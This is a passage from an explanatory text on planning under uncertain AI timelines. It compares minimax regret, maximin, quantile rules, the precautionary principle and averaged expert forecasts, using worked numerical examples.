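Starting earlier raises the regret if the arrival is late, and starting later raises the regret if it is early. The larger of the two regrets is therefore lowest when they are equal, which happens with a start in month 12, when both are 108.

| Start | Highest total cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Today (maximin) | 120 | 120 |
| Month 12 (minimax regret) | 228 | 108 |
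| Month 60 | 660 | 540 |

Month 12 is also the 10 percent quantile of a forecast that spreads the crossing evenly over the 120 months. Using minimax regret therefore means arguing about the last possible date instead of about probabilities. If the crossing could take up to 240 months, the start moves to month 24. If it could take 100 years, the upper end of Ord's interval, the measure would start in year 10, whereas the quantile rule applied to Ord's forecast would start it in year 3. Under minimax regret, including very late dates that hardly anyone expects can postpone the measure for years.

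According to Ord, people planning for AI often make the mistake of choosing the plan with the least regret instead of the greatest impact. They imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, but the work may still have been the best choice given what they knew. Ord means the feeling of regret, whereas Savage's regret is a calculated loss. The objection applies to both because neither depends on how likely the outcome is.

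Suppose a book would do 10 units of good if it came out in time and none otherwise, while a short project would certainly do 6. At Ord's 80 percent chance of being in time, the book's expected good is 8 units. But choosing the book would lose 6 units relative to the short project if the book came out too late, while choosing the short project would lose only 4 if the book would have been in time. Someone using minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible loss of this kind, would therefore choose the short project despite its lower expected good.

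### The precautionary principle

Under the legal rule known as the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

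In this form, the principle is compatible with the quantile rule, which can also call for action when a crossing is unlikely. It rules out one excuse for delay, but it does not specify which measure a state should adopt, how strict to make it or when to start. A stronger version, close to maximin, would forbid a technology until its developers had shown it was safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to the strong version of the precautionary principle because there are risks on every side. Banning a new drug may protect patients from its side effects but leave others to die of the disease it treats. With AI, releasing a model could help attackers, while holding it back could leave defenders without a tool for repairing their software. The principle counts against both choices, so it cannot decide between them. Sunstein argues that people find it helpful only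 because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

One reply is that precaution should guard against whichever loss is irreversible. This helps when the alternative is a short delay that people can make up later. But deaths of patients during the delay are also irreversible, and a ban may be hard to repeal, so planners still have to compare the size and likelihood of the losses.

Averaging the disputed forecasts is often simpler. Ord suggests that combining the views of several experts is a reasonable approach. Suppose one forecaster sees an even chance of a crossing within a year, and another rules out a crossing before 2040. If a planner gives the first a 20 percent chance of being right and the second an 80 percent chance, the combined chance of a crossing within a year is 10 percent. If starting a month late does nine times as much harm as starting a month early, the planner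 should start the measure in a year, even though the second forecaster is probably right in the planner's view. If the two harms were equal, the measure would start after 2040.
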